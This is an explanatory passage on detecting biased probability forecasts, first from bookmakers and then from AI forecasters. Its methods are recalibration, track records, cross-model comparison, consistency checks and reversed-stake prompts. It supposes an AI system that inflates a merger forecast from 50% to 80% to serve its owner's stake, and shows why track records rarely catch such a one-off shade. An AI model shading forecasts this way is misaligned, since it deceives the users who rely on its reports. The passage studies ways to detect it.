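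They then looked for single bookmakers whose odds were much more generous than the average. They subtracted five percentage points from the average implied probability and bet if any firm's odds were better than fair at that lower probability. If the average odds on a team were 2.00, they needed odds above 1/(0.50 − 0.05), or 2.22.

In a simulation at closing odds, this rule returned 3.5% over 56,435 bets, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. The simulation somewhat overstates the rule's return, because the researchers chose the five-point deduction partly for its results on past matches. They later made 672 bets, 265 of them with real money, for a combined return of 6.2%. Random betting would do at least that well about one time in 11. The researchers stopped betting within months because bookmakers had restricted their accounts, in one case to a maximum bet of $1.25.

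The average is a useful reference even if these profits were partly luck. But it cancels out shading only when firms shade in different directions. If one firm in ten shades a team by five points, the average moves by half a point. If all ten do, it moves by the full five, and comparing the firms won't reveal the shading.

Forecasters usually prefer closing odds to opening odds, because by the close bookmakers have seen the team news and the bets of skilled customers. Matter of Stats' *Removing Vig from Bookmaker Prices* found that no conversion method could make opening prices as accurate as closing ones. But a closing price can still be badly distorted, as Fujiyama Crest's was.

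Forecasters also tend to trust bookmakers with low margins, which leave less room for shading. Odds of 1.92 and 2.00 put player A between 50% and 52.1%, a much narrower range than before. Competition may also improve accuracy. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005) found in *Odds-setters as forecasters* that published odds on English football became better forecasts over five years, as growing competition made imprecise odds more costly. However, Goto and colleagues found no significant relationship between margin and accuracy at their five bookmakers, perhaps because high-margin firms watch low-margin ones.

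### Recalibrating against settled questions

An AI forecaster publishes no margin to analyse, but a reader can compare its old forecasts with what happened. A common method, *Platt scaling*, uses log-odds, ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)], where *q* is the stated probability:

corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*.

The reader chooses *a* and *b* to fit the settled questions. A negative *b* lowers every forecast, and an *a* below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%.

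Recalibration can help a lot. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut the average calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, from 10.4 points to 3.4 and improved its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. But the model still had a 72.3% chance of giving a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which tested seven models, recalibration greatly improved the scores of the four that had no special training for the task, but barely changed how any of the seven ranked the cases.

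Platt scaling preserves the ranking because it gives every forecast of 70% the same correction. If half of those forecasts are honest and the forecaster has raised the other half from 60%, the method moves them all to about 65%, which is too low for the honest forecasts and too high for the rest.

Correcting each type of question separately can reduce this problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for ForecastBench, where its model was overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from an economic database. But small categories provide little data. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) recalibrates a benchmark forecast only after 150 questions have settled. It then gives the record of a category with *n* settled questions a weight of *n*/(*n* + 50), and the overall record gets the rest. With ten settled questions, the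 category's own record gets a sixth of the weight.

### What a track record can and can't reveal

A track record can correct shading that is systematic, stays the same over time and affects many settled questions. An example is a forecaster that always reports a probability five points above its belief and has 1,000 settled questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events expected | Events that happened |
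|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 75 | 60 |
| 45% | 400 | 180 | 160 |
| 65% | 300 | 195 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 400 |

The forecasts are five points too high in every row. If the events are independent, chance would give the total a standard deviation of about 15 events, so a shortfall of 50 is very unlikely to be luck. The reader can subtract five points from the next forecast, turning 55% into 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the shading runs from about two to eight points, so the corrected figure could reasonably be from 47% to 53%.

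The reader can correct for the five points without knowing whether they come from a stake or from honest optimism. But the correction will fail if the cause changes, for example if a company changes the model's instructions or sells the shares that gave it a stake.

The forecaster still has an incentive to add five points even when readers subtract them. Suppose its gain from the audience rises at a constant rate with the corrected probability, and it also receives a quadratic score on its original report. An extra point in the report brings the same gain from the audience as before, so adding five points remains its best strategy. If it became honest, readers would underestimate the probability of every event by five points until they noticed the change.

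Suppose an AI system has no stake in 999 routine questions and answers them all honestly. On the last question, the merger, it believes the chance of approval is 50% but reports 80%. The 999 honest forecasts match their results, apart from chance, so recalibrating on them would not change the 80%. Across all 1,000 questions, reporting 80% instead of 50% raises the average stated probability by only 0.03 percentage points and lowers the system's expected average quadratic score by 0.00009.

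The result of the merger doesn't settle whether the forecast was shaded. There is a 50% chance that the regulator approves the merger, which would make the false forecast look good. A block would be only weak evidence of shading, because an event with an honest 80% forecast still fails to happen one time in five. Similarly, nobody could have told from years of accurate starting prices at Ascot that Fujiyama Crest's price would be wrong.

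A reader's ability to detect shading depends on how many settled questions involve a similar stake. For events near 50%, detecting a 30-point shade with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 22 settled questions. Detecting a five-point shade takes about 780. If a firm asks its system about two mergers a year, a reader would need 11 years of results to detect even the 30-point shade.

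### Comparing models from different developers

Comparing forecasts with each other takes much less data than comparing them with results, because each result is only a yes or no. Suppose one developer's model usually reports probabilities two percentage points higher than a rival's, but seven points higher on questions where its developer would gain. The extra five points suggest shading. If the gap between the models varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31 questions where the developer would gain are enough to detect the extra five points with 80% probability, even if none has settled yet.

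This comparison might also flag the merger forecast. If the system reports 80% while several rivals with the same evidence report about 50%, the gap is far outside the usual range. The reader can't be sure which model is wrong, but knows that this forecast should be checked more closely.

The comparison misses any bias that the models share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 settled questions from Metaculus. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, so agreement between them would have wrongly suggested that their estimates were unbiased.

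Spiro also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and concluded that they behaved like a single oracle with some noise. That figure exaggerates the similarity, because each model's error is its forecast minus the result, and the result is the same for every model. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses with guesses that varied independently by about 10 points around 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96.

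*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring how much models' forecasts differed. It tested five models on 113 questions and searched for the best average of five forecasts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that leaving either out lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. The sample was small, and the paper chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so the exact numbers aren't reliable.

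Grok 4 is valuable because the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the group's forecast. A model that always agrees with the others adds nothing to that distance. A reader who wants to correct for shading should therefore choose models that differ in their training as well as in their owners. There may not be many such models, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity among models from 20 providers.

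### Asking logically linked questions

A reader with access to only one model can check its answers against each other. Suppose the merger's approval depends largely on whether the regulator finds a competition problem. In separate conversations, the reader asks for the chance that it finds none, the chance of approval in that case and the chance of approval otherwise. If the answers are 50%, 80% and 20%, the overall chance of approval should be

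0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

A direct answer of 80% contradicts this. To make 80% consistent, the system would also have to misstate some of the other probabilities, for example by giving 75%, 95% and 35%. That makes the false report harder to maintain, and the regulator may announce its view on competition months before its final decision.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster, and counted it as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites 58% of the time on questions from forecasting sites.

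More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. The check that best predicted accuracy tested whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of another given the first, equals the chance of both. On the questions from forecasting sites, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve, and a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks.

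Newer models still contradict themselves, but less obviously. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven models passed almost all the simple checks but had more trouble combining probabilities over a hidden cause, as in the merger example. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average discrepancy equivalent to about two percentage points for a probability near 50%. Within every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, so a contradiction is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

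Asking a model related questions together can hide contradictions in its probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3% to two ranges of returns, but 81.7% to the combined range, instead of their sum, 78.3%. When they asked one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B, about all 14 possible events together, its contradictions almost disappeared. Someone looking for shading should therefore ask each question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its answers to fit each other.

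Andrews and Sarkar also added a note that the user had invested about 10% of their savings in the company. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent, but the same happened when the note said that the user had drunk coffee that morning. So a contradiction can show that an answer is unreliable without showing that a stake made it unreliable.

### Reversing the stated stake

The reversed-stake test proposed earlier for researchers can also correct a single forecast. Suppose the model gives the merger a 74% chance of approval when the reader's firm would profit from approval, and 62% when it would profit from rejection. If repeated answers confirm the difference, the midpoint of 68% is a reasonable correction.

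The midpoint is right only if the model shades equally in both directions. Suppose its estimate is 85% and it would shade by 30 points either way. It can't report more than 100%, so it reports 100% and 55%, and the midpoint is 77.5%. A third version with no stated stake would help reveal the unequal shading.

*OptimismBench* tested a milder change, describing the same situation as happening to a stranger, to the model itself or to a close friend of the user. The models' estimates moved by less than two points, which suggests that their general optimism wasn't an attempt to please the user. But the test only changed who the outcome would affect and didn't give anyone a reason to want the opposite result.

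Rewording the question can reverse a stake only if the stake comes from the question. If training has made a model favour its developer, adding that the user would gain from the developer's failure doesn't remove that preference. The model would probably shade its answers to both wordings in the developer's favour, so their midpoint would be shaded too.
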